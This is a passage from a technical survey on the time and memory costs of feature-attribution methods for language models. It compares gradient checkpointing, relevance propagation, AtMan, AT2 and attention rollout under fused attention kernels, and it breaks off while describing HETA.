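A backward pass applies the chain rule, starting from the target. At each layer, it converts the target's derivatives with respect to the layer's output into derivatives with respect to the layer's input. For example, the neuron with a gate of 3 and a value of 4 has a product of 12. If the gate rises by 0.01, the product rises by 0.04, so the derivative with respect to the gate is 4, which is the other factor. The software can compute this only if it still has that factor from the forward pass. SiLU, softmax and RMSNorm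 also require numbers from the forward pass, because their slopes depend on their inputs.

Matrix multiplications are less demanding. If y = Wx, and g holds the derivatives of the target with respect to y, then

derivatives with respect to x = Wᵀg

derivatives with respect to W = gxᵀ

Training computes two gradients for each multiplication by a weight matrix, one with respect to the input x and one with respect to the weights. Attribution leaves the weights frozen, so it needs only the gradient with respect to x. The formula for that gradient doesn't contain x, so the software doesn't need to store x for this multiplication. Skipping the weight gradient also halves the arithmetic in the backward pass. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and each gradient takes about two more. The total is about six for a training step and four for an attribution, so a backward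 pass through a frozen model should take about as long as a forward pass.

Freezing the weights saves even more memory than time. Training Llama-3.1-8B would take another 16 GB for the derivatives of the weights, and about 64 GB for the two running averages per weight that the common optimiser Adam keeps in 32-bit format. Attribution needs neither, but deep-learning libraries usually compute weight derivatives unless the user switches them off. Leaving them on doubles the memory the model takes up.

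Here is what an ordinary implementation keeps for one token in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, assuming frozen weights and a fused attention kernel:

| Stored activations | Numbers per token |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalisations | 8,192 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6,144 |
| Attention output | 4,096 |
| Gate before SiLU, gate after SiLU, and the value it multiplies | 43,008 |
| Total | 61,440 |

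At 2 bytes per number, the activations stored for the 8,192 prompt tokens take up 1.0 GB per layer and 32 GB over all 32 layers, twice as much as the weights. More than two thirds of these numbers come from the feed-forward block, because it is so wide. The KV cache for the same prompt takes up 1.07 GB, a thirtieth of the 32 GB.

The logits can also use a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, computing them at all 8,192 prompt positions takes 2.1 GB. The target depends only on the 512 positions that predict the answer, and computing logits at only those positions takes 0.13 GB.

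### Counting the passes

Input-times-gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. It scores each token by multiplying the input by the gradient and summing over the token's embedding. At 0.4 seconds per pass, the running example takes about 0.8 seconds. The target can be the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a single number, so a 512-token answer needs only one backward pass unless someone wants separate scores for each answer token.

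A derivative describes only very small changes, and in a deep network it can swing sharply from one point to the next. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad therefore average it over m points. For Integrated Gradients, with a baseline x₀ (often all zeros) and the real input x, this gives

score = (x − x₀) × average over k = 1, …, m of the gradient at x₀ + (k/m)(x − x₀)

SmoothGrad instead adds random noise to the input m times and averages the m gradients, so it also needs a forward and a backward pass for each noisy input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, used m = 20 for both methods. On the running example, these 40 passes would take 16 seconds, more than twice as long as ContextCite with 32 shortened runs. Memory use does not grow with m, since the software can process the noisy inputs one at a time.

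Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. LXT, the library that implements AttnLRP, has an efficient version that rewrites the propagation rules as an input-times-gradient calculation, so it takes about as much time and memory as computing an ordinary gradient.

### Gradients of something other than a logit

Most gradient methods explain one token's logit. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to attribute the whole predicted distribution with a single backward pass.

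The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of the model's final vector with respect to every entry of one token's embedding. Computing all of J takes one backward pass per entry of the final vector. For Llama-3.1-8B that would take 4,096 passes, or 27 minutes on the running example. But if we only need the final vector's movement in one direction v, a single pass gives vᵀJ for every token in the prompt. A token's score is the length of its vᵀJ, which is proportional to the furthest that a small, fixed-size change to its embedding could move the final vector along v.

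There are three choices of v:

- Semantic Scope uses the output vector of a chosen token. This measures the sensitivity of that token's logit and is the ordinary gradient norm.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself. A longer final vector scales up all the logits and makes the prediction more confident, so this finds the tokens that control confidence.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to the final vector alters the predicted probabilities most.

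Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the natural measure of change between two distributions, because the gradient is zero at the original input. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the original input is a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every token. The curvature with respect to the final vector isn't zero, and it can be computed from the logits and the output matrix without another pass through the network. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues take the direction of greatest curvature as v. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the scores only marginally and took 256 times as many backward passes.

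The tests covered six models with 1 to 4 billion weights, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The tasks were LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and German-to-English translation. For 1,000 passages per task, the tests replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Of the remaining two comparisons, one was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, which was translation with Gemma 3 4B.

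The best Scope sometimes beat input-times-gradient only narrowly. On LAMBADA with Llama 3.2 1B, the summary score was −1.32 for the best Scope and −1.28 for input-times-gradient, where lower is better and random removal scored −0.26. With Qwen2.5 3B the gap was wider, at −1.55 against −1.39. The strong results for Fisher and Temperature Scope are more surprising, because the test is about one particular token and neither method takes that token as an input. All three Scopes score a word by a length, which can't be negative, so they cannot show that a word such as "Dutch" in the earlier example counted against the answer.

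In the same results, Integrated Gradients clearly beat input-times-gradient in only one of the 12 combinations and clearly lost in six, even though it used extra passes to average over 20 points. Achtibat and colleagues, however, found it well ahead on Llama 2-7B. Averaging over more points therefore helps sometimes, but not reliably.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass in one example on an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, with weight derivatives switched off. Based on operation counts, the two passes should take roughly the same time. Fixed overheads probably matter a good deal in passes this short, so the ratio may not be the same for 8,192 tokens.

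### Gradient checkpointing

Thirty-two gigabytes of activations is too much for many GPUs, but the software doesn't have to hold them all at the same time. Gradient checkpointing, which Chen and colleagues described in 2016 as a way to train deep networks, trades some of the memory for time:

1. Run the forward pass, keeping only the residual stream as it enters each layer.
2. Go to the last layer. Recompute its internal activations from the saved input.
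3. Run the backward pass through that layer, then discard its activations.
4. Repeat with the layer before it, down to the first.

In the running example, the residual stream at one layer is 8,192 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 67 MB at 2 bytes per number. Storing it for all 32 layers takes 2.1 GB. The full set of activations for the layer being recomputed takes another 1.0 GB, for a total of 3.2 GB instead of 32 GB. The answer's 512 tokens add 6% to either total.

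The software computes each layer twice, so an attribution now takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. That seems a very good trade because the model and its activations fit in about 20 GB, compared with 17 GB for plain inference with its KV cache.

Checkpointing saves memory on longer prompts too, but the total still grows with length. The checkpoints take 262,144 bytes per token, twice as much as the KV cache. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's maximum, they would take 34 GB and the recomputed layer another 16 GB, compared with a total of about 500 GB without checkpointing.

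Memory can also grow more slowly than the number of layers. If the software stores only every k-th layer's input as a checkpoint, it keeps fewer checkpoints but must recompute k layers at a time and hold their activations. When a checkpoint and a layer's activations are about the same size, memory use is lowest when k is the square root of the number of layers, and it grows in proportion to that square root. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's activations are 15 times as large as its checkpoint, so wide spacing saves little or no memory. Keeping every second input would take 3.1 GB, only slightly less than keeping all of them.

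### AtMan's case against backpropagation

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) argued that explanations based on backpropagation use too much memory for deployed models, because backpropagation takes almost twice as much GPU memory as a forward pass. An operator would then have to leave half of each GPU's memory unused during ordinary inference, or run a separate copy of the model just for explanations.

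Their alternative, AtMan, uses only forward passes. It leaves the prompt intact and reduces the model's attention to one token at a time. In every head and layer, AtMan takes the attention scores from every position to token i and multiplies them by 1 − f before the softmax. The token's attribution is the resulting rise in the loss (the negative log-probability of the target). Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, so the scores shrink to a tenth. In their example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and", and the target is "fries". The word "burgers" gets the highest attribution.

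Suppressing one token at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out when information is repeated. The problem is worst with images, where one object covers many tokens. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens whose embeddings are similar to the chosen token's. If the cosine similarity s between the two embeddings is at least 0.7, AtMan multiplies the other token's scores by 1 − 0.9s. At s = 0.8, the scores shrink to 28% of their original value. This can catch a repeated word, but probably not a fact that the report states twice in different words.

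Multiplication is also an odd way to suppress attention. Before normalisation, a score of 5 gives a weight of e⁵, about 148, and AtMan reduces this to e^0.5, about 1.6. But a score of −5 becomes −0.5, which raises its weight from 0.007 to 0.6. Adding a negative constant to the score would avoid this. Deiseroth and colleagues kept multiplication because, on images, such a version did slightly better for single tokens but slightly worse with similar tokens included.

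The AtMan paper compares AtMan with a 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines attention weights with their gradients. On one 80 GB A100 GPU, with prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward pass. The 2021 method used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on the larger models or longer prompts.

A more practical test used prompts averaging 165 tokens, of which 144 were the image to be explained. Both methods ran in a four-stage pipeline. AtMan processed 16 suppressed versions together, and Chefer's method had some memory savings. AtMan took 1 to 3 seconds, roughly ten times as long as Chefer's method. But with memory capped at 80 GB, Chefer's method still failed on a model with 34 billion weights, and AtMan didn't. Even input-times-gradient increased memory use by more than 50% and failed in the tests up to that size.

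In their first comparison, Deiseroth and colleagues ran a full backward pass, and derivatives for all the weights would by themselves double the memory. They repeated it with gradients switched off for everything except the attention tensors, and reported the same overall conclusion. The 34B model left little room in either case, since its weights take 68 GB of the 80 GB available. But the residual checkpoints for a 165-token prompt would take well under 1 GB, so a gradient method might well have fitted with careful checkpointing.

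The argument about deployment is stronger than the benchmark, because spare memory on a server is rarely idle. On an 80 GB GPU, Llama-3.1-8B leaves 64 GB free, enough for the caches of 56 conversations as long as the running example. A checkpointed backward pass would displace about three of them for a second or so. AtMan would displace fewer, but it would keep the GPU busy for as long as leave-one-out does, which is minutes at best. Deiseroth and colleagues note that idle GPUs could share the passes, but this wouldn't reduce the total computation.

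### Depth against length

A year later, Achtibat and colleagues set out the same trade from the other side. They compared relevance propagation with checkpointing against removal methods that need a pass per token, such as AtMan:

| Method | Growth in time, counted in passes | Growth in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation with checkpointing | constant | with the square root of the number of layers |
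| Removal, one token at a time | in proportion to the number of tokens | constant |

The paper's text says memory grows logarithmically, but square-root growth matches the two forward passes and one backward pass it describes. Time and memory also both increase with prompt length, despite the label "constant". Each pass takes longer on a longer prompt, and the table counts memory relative to a single forward pass, which itself needs more memory.

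They then measured both approaches on Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion weights, on a server with four 40 GB A100 GPUs, using prompts from 32 to 4,096 tokens. The removal methods could handle the 70B model at its full context of 4,096 tokens, but relevance propagation ran out of memory, even with checkpointing.

Llama 2-70B's 70 billion weights take 140 GB at 2 bytes each, and the four GPUs have 160 GB in total. That left 20 GB, or about 5 GB per GPU, for everything else. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its checkpoints at 4,096 tokens take 5.4 GB in total and would have fitted. The recomputed layer probably caused the failure, because Achtibat and colleagues ran the models without FlashAttention, and a single copy of one layer's attention weights takes 2.1 GB.

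In both failed tests, the model's weights alone nearly filled the GPU memory, taking up 85% of it for the 34B model and 88% for Llama 2-70B. Four 80 GB GPUs would have left 180 GB beyond the weights in the second test, instead of 20 GB.

Removal is also impractical, even when it fits in memory. For a 4,096-token input, it needs 4,096 passes of a 70B model, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. This takes over an hour and a half at 400 trillion operations per second, which is faster than an A100 can run.

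On the running example the options compare as follows, counting a forward and a backward pass as 0.4 seconds each:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time | Memory beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient, everything stored | 1 | 1 | 0.8 s | 34 GB |
| Input-times-gradient, Jacobian Scopes or relevance propagation, with checkpointing | 2 | 1 | 1.2 s | 3.4 GB |
| Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, 20 points, with checkpointing | 40 | 20 | 24 s | 3.4 GB |
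| ContextCite, 32 runs on half the sentences | 32 | 0 | 6–7 s | about 1 GB |
| AtMan, by sentence | 401 | 0 | 2.7 min | about 1 GB |
| AtMan, by token | 8,193 | 0 | 55 min | about 1 GB |

These figures assume fused attention kernels throughout, which not every method can use. A single checkpointed backward pass is hard to beat on time and memory for anyone who has the weights and a few spare gigabytes. Among removal methods, ContextCite comes closest to matching it.

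### Quantising, splitting and offloading

The weights take up most of the memory, so shrinking them is often the most effective step. Quantisation stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B shrinks from 16 GB to about 4 GB, and Llama 2-70B from 140 GB to 35 GB. In the benchmark above, storing the 70B model at 4 bits would have left 125 GB free. The activations usually stay at 16 bits, so the checkpoints remain the same size.

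A backward pass works with quantized weights because it only has to multiply by them. The software expands each matrix to 16 bits when it needs it, in both the forward and backward passes. According to LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*, Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion weights, needs about 30 GB of GPU memory with 4-bit weights and checkpointing. At 16 bits, the weights alone would need 93 GB. The relevance scores should stay in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, to prevent numerical errors.

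However, quantisation changes the model and may change its explanations. Achtibat and colleagues used 4-bit weights for Mixtral but left the effect on relevance scores as an open question. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared explanations before and after quantisation and found that the effect of 4-bit weights depended heavily on the architecture. For DenseNet-161, the correlation between the two sets of explanations was 0.975 using Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images, and 0.984 using LIME. It was only 0.593 for EfficientNet-B0 using Grad-CAM and 0.283 for MobileNet-V2 using LIME.

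For language models, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantisation made feature attributions less faithful on average, especially in smaller models. The models wrote these attributions when prompted, so the result shows that a quantised model may describe itself less accurately. It does not show whether attributions computed from the model's gradients still identify the right words.

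The model to explain is the one that produced the answer. If a service runs the 4-bit version, the attribution should be computed on that version rather than on the 16-bit original. If the 16-bit model produced the answer and is quantised only to save memory during attribution, the quantised copy is a stand-in, though it should be much closer to the original than a smaller model from the same family.

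Splitting the model across GPUs leaves the calculation unchanged apart from rounding. The simplest way is to put layers 1 to 16 on one GPU and layers 17 to 32 on another. Each GPU keeps the checkpoints for its own layers. The GPUs exchange only the residual stream, which is 67 MB in the running example, on the forward pass and derivatives of the same size on the backward pass. With a single prompt, one GPU is idle while the other works, so the split adds memory but not speed. Removal methods suit this pipeline better because their many independent runs can keep all the GPUs busy. Splitting every matrix across the GPUs lets them work on one prompt at the same time, but they must exchange results within every layer.

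Offloading moves data to the computer's main memory and fetches it when needed. It also leaves the scores unchanged. A PCIe 4 connection can realistically transfer 25 GB per second, so moving the 2.1 GB of checkpoints takes less than a tenth of a second each way. Fetching the 140 GB of weights in Llama 2-70B takes 5.6 seconds and must be repeated for every pass, so the transfers for two forward passes and one backward pass take 17 seconds. For leave-one-out over 400 sentences, the transfers would take 37 minutes, unless the software processed many shortened prompts each time it fetched a layer. A method that needs few passes therefore has an even larger advantage when the weights don't fit on the GPU.

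### A trillion parameters

The largest open models are far bigger than these examples, but their checkpoints have grown much less than their weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, a mixture-of-experts model from 2026, has 1 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. It has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 wide. Moonshot AI distributes it with 4-bit weights, which take at least 500 GB, and in practice closer to 600 GB because some parts stay at higher precision.

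For the prompt in the running example, one checkpoint takes 117 MB and all 61 take 7.2 GB. The recomputed layer might add 2 or 3 GB. So the extra memory for a backward pass is about three times what Llama-3.1-8B needs, while the weights at 16 bits would take about 125 times as much space as Llama's. Time grows with the number of active weights, which is 32 billion here, so each pass takes about four times as many operations as it does in Llama-3.1-8B.

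Whether this fits again depends on how much GPU memory is free. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 GB in total, so another 10 GB makes little difference. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB, and the weights leave about 5 GB free on each, the same margin as in the Llama 2-70B benchmark. Expanding all the weights to 16 bits in advance would take 2 TB, which requires a second H200 server.

The hardware a model needs depends heavily on the format of its weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* runs on one server of H200s or B200s with 8-bit weights, and on one server of H100s or A100s with 4-bit weights. At 16 bits, its 675 billion weights would take 1,350 GB, more than eight H200s can hold.

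Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, is larger still. It has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers of the same width. At 4 bits each, the weights take 1.4 TB. Checkpoints for the running example would take 11 GB, less than 1% of that. But K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, and at that length the checkpoints would take another 1.4 TB. The checkpoint figures are rough because K3 changes how layers build on one another's outputs.

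K3 stores activations in 8 bits as well, which complicates the backward pass further. Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so an exact derivative would be useless. The usual remedy is to treat the slope of the rounding as 1 in the backward pass. The resulting scores are for a slightly smoother model than the one that produced the answer.

For now, software is probably a bigger obstacle than memory. For K2.6, Moonshot AI recommends the inference engines vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers, which are fast because their code does only what a forward pass needs. A backward pass generally requires loading the model into other software that supports gradients for the model's 4-bit format and attention layers. The efficient version of LXT supports model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not Kimi. Removal methods can use the existing engines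 unchanged, and an operator may value that more than the reduction in passes that a backward method offers.

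## Can a method work with attention kernels that never store the attention matrix?

The memory figures for backward passes are based on a fused attention kernel, which computes attention without storing the full matrix of attention weights. Several attribution methods read or change that matrix, so they can't use this fast kernel unless they get the weights some other way.

### How FlashAttention avoids the matrix

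In the running example, each head compares 8,192 queries with 8,192 keys, which gives 67 million attention weights. With 32 heads and 2 bytes per weight, the matrix takes 4.3 GB per layer. All 32 layers together would need 137 GB, more than eight times as much as the model. Grouped-query attention doesn't shrink the matrix, because heads that share keys still have their own queries. The matrix grows with the square of the sequence length, so at 131,072 tokens a single layer would need 1.1 TB.

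FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the same output in blocks small enough to fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, for example 128 queries by 128 keys. Because each softmax weight depends on every score in its row, the kernel uses a running softmax. *LaCache* (2026) describes what the kernel keeps for each query: the highest score so far, a running sum of exponentials, and an unnormalised running total of the values.

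Suppose a query's first block contains scores of 2 and 1, for tokens with values of 10 and 20 (real values are vectors), and the second block contains a score of 4 for a token with value 30:

1. After the first block, the highest score is 2. The sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368, and the total is 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36.
2. The second block raises the highest score to 4. The kernel multiplies the old sum and total by e^(2−4) = 0.135 to put them on the new scale, then adds 1 to the sum and 30 to the total. This gives 1.185 and 32.35.
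3. The output is 32.35 / 1.185 = 27.3, exactly what an ordinary softmax over all three scores would give.

The backward pass needs the attention weights again, and the kernel recomputes them. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *FlashBoB*, list what FlashAttention saves for this purpose: the output and one number per row, the log-normaliser L, which is the logarithm of the row's sum of exponentials. With L, the kernel can rebuild any block of weights from the queries and keys:

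weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j) − L(i))

In the running example, L takes about 1 MB per layer. The derivative of the target with respect to a score is then

derivative for score(i, j) = weight(i, j) × [ derivative for weight(i, j) − D(i) ]

where D(i) is the average of the weights' derivatives over row i, with the weights themselves as the averaging weights. This looks as if it requires another trip along the whole row, but D(i) equals the dot product of the row's output with the output's derivative, and the kernel has both. An ordinary backward pass can therefore run in blocks from start to finish.

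Without the fused kernel, software that uses gradient checkpointing holds only one layer's attention matrix at a time, along with a matrix of derivatives of the same size. The extra memory for a backward pass on the running example then rises from 3.4 GB to 12 or 13 GB, which an 80 GB GPU can easily supply. But on the same GPU, Llama-3.1-8B would run out of memory at about 20,000 tokens, well short of the 128,000 it accepts.

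### Which methods need the matrix?

Raw attention, attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention all need the attention weights, which FlashAttention computes but doesn't return. Raw attention averages the weights that the answer tokens give to each source over all heads and layers. Attention rollout also multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information that travels through intermediate tokens. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by its derivative before averaging.

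| What the method needs | Examples | With a fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's output | Leave-one-out, ContextCite and SPEX, when they delete text | Runs unchanged |
| Ordinary derivatives | Input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients, Jacobian Scopes | Runs unchanged |
| Rescaled derivatives | AttnLRP in the current LXT | Needs small changes outside the kernel |
| Some rows of weights | Raw attention from the answer, AT2 | Recomputes those rows |
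| All rows of weights | Attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention | Needs the matrix or extra block-by-block code |
| Altered scores | AtMan | Needs a programmable kernel |

Removal methods run unchanged only if they delete text. Some hide a source with an attention mask instead, which lets the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Hiding a sentence from all other tokens requires only a list of tokens to ignore, which FlashAttention accepts. Hiding it from the answer alone, while the rest of the prompt can still attend to it, requires a mask over pairs of tokens. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the Transformers library's documentation, states that the library's FlashAttention-2 option doesn't accept these masks, while its default option does.

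Mistakes with masks can go unnoticed. The software adds a floating-point mask to the attention scores, so 0 keeps a token and minus infinity hides it. Someone who uses 1 for "keep" and 0 for "hide" gets a mask that hides nothing, and the resulting attributions are meaningless.

AtMan multiplies attention scores inside the kernel. FlexAttention, a programmable kernel in the deep-learning library PyTorch, applies a user's function to each score before the softmax and passes it the positions of the query and key. Multiplying all the scores for one token by 0.1 takes a line or two of code. AtMan should therefore be able to run without storing the attention matrix, though it would still need many forward passes.

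### Relevance propagation without the matrix

The 2024 benchmark of AttnLRP was run with FlashAttention off because the code needed the attention weights. This is no longer necessary because AttnLRP's library, LXT, now includes instructions for fused kernels, and the changes they require are small.

AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product in the attention block: queries times keys, and attention weights times values. For weights times values, LXT halves the derivative of the attention output before it enters the kernel's backward pass, which halves everything that flows back to both the weights and the values. For queries times keys, it halves the query and key derivatives that the kernel returns. The softmax between the two products needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it equals the input times the ordinary derivative. The kernel therefore runs unmodified,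 and LXT only rescales three derivatives outside it.

A script benefits from these kernels only if its settings allow them. The Llama example in LXT's *Quickstart* doesn't set an attention option, so Transformers uses its default, which is the fastest kernel available. The GPT-2 example sets attention to "eager", the version that stores the matrix, so that line is worth checking first when adapting the example for long prompts.

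Other backward rules need their own kernels. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the model on the same answer, one with the original prompt and one with the source tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then divides the whole difference in log-probability among the source tokens. To do this, it replaces the derivative at every step with the slope of the line between the two runs. If an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies goes from 4 to 6, the product rises by 2.2. DeltaTrace credits the value with its change times the mean weight, 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, and the weight with its change times the mean value, 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. These credits add up to exactly 2.2.

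An unmodified FlashAttention kernel can't do this, because each block needs the weights from both runs. The softmax is even harder to handle. Like an ordinary backward pass, DeltaTrace subtracts a row average, but its averaging weights depend on both runs, so the dot product that ordinarily gives D(i) no longer works. Liang and colleagues wrote a kernel that sweeps along each row once to collect the average and again to pass the slopes back. Its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, as FlashAttention's does.

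A complete attribution takes two forward passes and one reverse pass, plus recomputing each layer's activations. On the running example, this might take 2 seconds or a little more. In a test with 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, about 16 GB of it for the weights. FlashTrace, another 2026 method designed for long answers, took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB.

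### Recomputing only the rows that matter

Raw attention needs the weights only from the answer tokens, which are 512 of the 8,704 rows in the running example. Software can recompute these rows after an ordinary fast run:

1. Run the model with the fused kernel. In each layer, save the incoming vectors at the 512 positions that predict answer tokens. This takes 134 MB for all 32 layers.
2. Take one layer and compute the queries from its saved vectors. The keys are still in the KV cache. If the software has discarded the cache, it must save the vectors for the whole text, which takes 2.3 GB, and recompute the keys as well.
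3. Compare the queries with the keys and apply the softmax. The weights on the prompt take about 270 MB, compared with 4.3 GB for the full matrix.
4. Add up the weights on each source, discard the rows and go on to the next layer.

With the keys at hand, this takes about 1.7 trillion operations, or roughly 1% of a forward pass.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, do this in a robot controller. The controller has to avoid every object except the one the robot is reaching for, so it must identify that object 20 times a second. Park and colleagues found a few attention heads in the model that steers the robot that reliably attend to the target object, and used only the best one, head 3 in layer 12. A hook, a small function that runs whenever a layer does, copies the layer's input during the normal forward pass. The controller then recomputes the attention weights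 between the robot's action tokens and the image tokens. This takes 0.8 milliseconds, while the whole safety system takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

They apply the softmax to the image tokens alone, so the recomputed weights differ from the model's own by a factor that depends on the query. This matters little for finding the object that gets the most attention. It would matter for a method that compares heads, because a head that puts little weight on the image would appear to put as much there as a head that puts most of its weight on it. The steps above avoid the problem by including all the keys in the softmax.

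Another option is to store the attention weights during generation, when each step produces only one row per head. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, a 2026 paper on models that reason about images, uses ordinary attention in the layers that link text to images and FlashAttention in the rest. It mainly stores weights from layers 11 to 20, which contributed most to the attributions. Storing the attention weights from ten layers in the running example would take 2.7 GB.

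Even the selected rows become large on longer prompts. With 131,072 prompt tokens, the rows for a 512-token answer take 4.3 GB per layer. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) gives a block-by-block calculation for cases where only the sum over all queries matters. It computes the log-normalisers first, then rebuilds each block of weights and adds it to the running sums. The result is one number per head and token, which takes 8.4 MB per layer at this length.

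### Learning which heads to use

Raw attention treats all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B alike. AT2, the learned estimator by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses the same rows but treats each head's attention as a separate feature. For source s and head h in layer l, the feature is the total weight on the source's tokens, averaged over the answer tokens:

a(l, h, s) = (1 / number of answer tokens) × sum of the weights from each answer token to each token of s

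The attribution score is a weighted sum of these features:

score(s) = sum over all layers and heads of θ(l, h) × a(l, h, s)

The 1,024 coefficients θ are the same for every prompt. Training works much like ContextCite, except that it fits one set of coefficients to many examples:

1. Take 2,000 prompts with answers that the model has generated.
2. For each one, hide a random half of the prompt's tokens with an attention mask and measure the probability of the answer. Do this 32 times.
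3. Predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust θ to make the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the measured probabilities, after the same log(p / (1 − p)) conversion that ContextCite uses.

Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as using raw attention, and takes 1,000 steps of 512 examples each. The measurements take the most compute, requiring 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. At the length of the running example, they would take about seven hours on the GPU assumed earlier.

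The coefficients carry over well to new material. AT2 did about as well after training on Dolly 15k, a general instruction dataset, as after training on the task being tested. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B with HotpotQA questions on an A100 GPU. Even when it recomputed the attention weights from saved hidden states, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass. By these figures, the backward pass took around four times as long as the forward pass, rather than about the same time, perhaps because the software also computed weight derivatives. A more efficient backward pass would narrow the gap, but AT2 would still be faster.

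The measured time is far above the 1% of a forward pass estimated from the operation count for the running example. HotpotQA prompts are short, so fixed overheads probably account for much of the measured time. AT2 also can't save time by using only a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, because the large coefficients are spread fairly evenly across its layers, whereas in Phi-3.5-mini they are concentrated in the middle layers.

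Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes, as many as a method that needs 32 passes per explanation uses for 2,000 explanations. After training, AT2 needs about half a pass per explanation, or one and a half if the hidden states weren't saved and the model has to process the text again. AT2 therefore uses less compute in total after somewhere between 2,030 and 2,100 explanations. A service that explains 10,000 answers a day would reach that point in about five hours, but a researcher with only 50 outputs to explain would not reach it.

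The lengths of the texts change this somewhat. ContextCite's 32 runs on the running example are only half as long as full runs, which reduces the computation it needs. AT2 also needs less because the Dolly prompts used to train it have at most 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 tokens. Measured in tokens processed, AT2 would break even after at most about 1,500 explanations of this length.

AT2 breaks even much later against input-times-gradient with checkpointing, which takes three passes. That point comes at 26,000 to 43,000 explanations. The main reasons to choose AT2 over a gradient are therefore the quality of its scores and that it needs no backward pass once it is trained. Each new model also needs new coefficients, so a team that replaces its model every month has to repeat the training every month.

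Attribution that takes less than one extra pass can become part of answering a question. In a test on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages using ContextCite's method with 32 removals.

### Attention rollout in blocks

An answer token can draw on a sentence without attending to it. If token C gives a weight of 0.6 to token B, and B gave a weight of 0.5 to token A in the layer before, then some of what C receives came from A. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, counts this path as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It averages the weights of all heads in a layer to get a matrix A, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

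rollout = (½A₃₂ + ½I) × (½A₃₁ + ½I) × … × (½A₁ + ½I)

Each row of the result gives the scores for one output position. Recomputing 512 rows isn't enough here, because the path from C to A runs through B's row, and B can be any token in the prompt.

In the running example, one matrix averaged over heads takes 134 MB, so a kernel that averaged the heads as it ran could produce the full rollout with modest memory. At 131,072 tokens, however, each averaged matrix would take 34 GB.

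For a single target, nobody needs the full product. We can start with the target's row r in the last layer and multiply it by one layer's matrix at a time, so that the only thing to store between layers is a vector with one number per token. Each step requires the product of r with the attention weights, and FlashAttention already computes a product of this form. In its backward pass, the derivatives for the values are

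derivatives for the values = (attention weights)ᵀ × (derivatives for the output)

If we replace the derivatives for the output with r, the existing kernel should compute the product we want block by block. Doing this for all 32 layers would add less arithmetic than one forward pass. Rollout therefore depends on the full matrix mostly because of how people have programmed it.

Gradient-weighted attention is harder to compute with these kernels. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, and FlashAttention computes both numbers within a block but then discards them. A custom kernel could multiply them first, but the standard kernels don't offer this.

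### Differentiating twice

A few methods use second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The main example is HETA, from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. It gives token i the score

score(i) = M(i) × [ β × S(i) + γ × K(i) ]

- M(i) comes from a form of attention rollout that ends at the target token and also takes the size of the value vectors into account.
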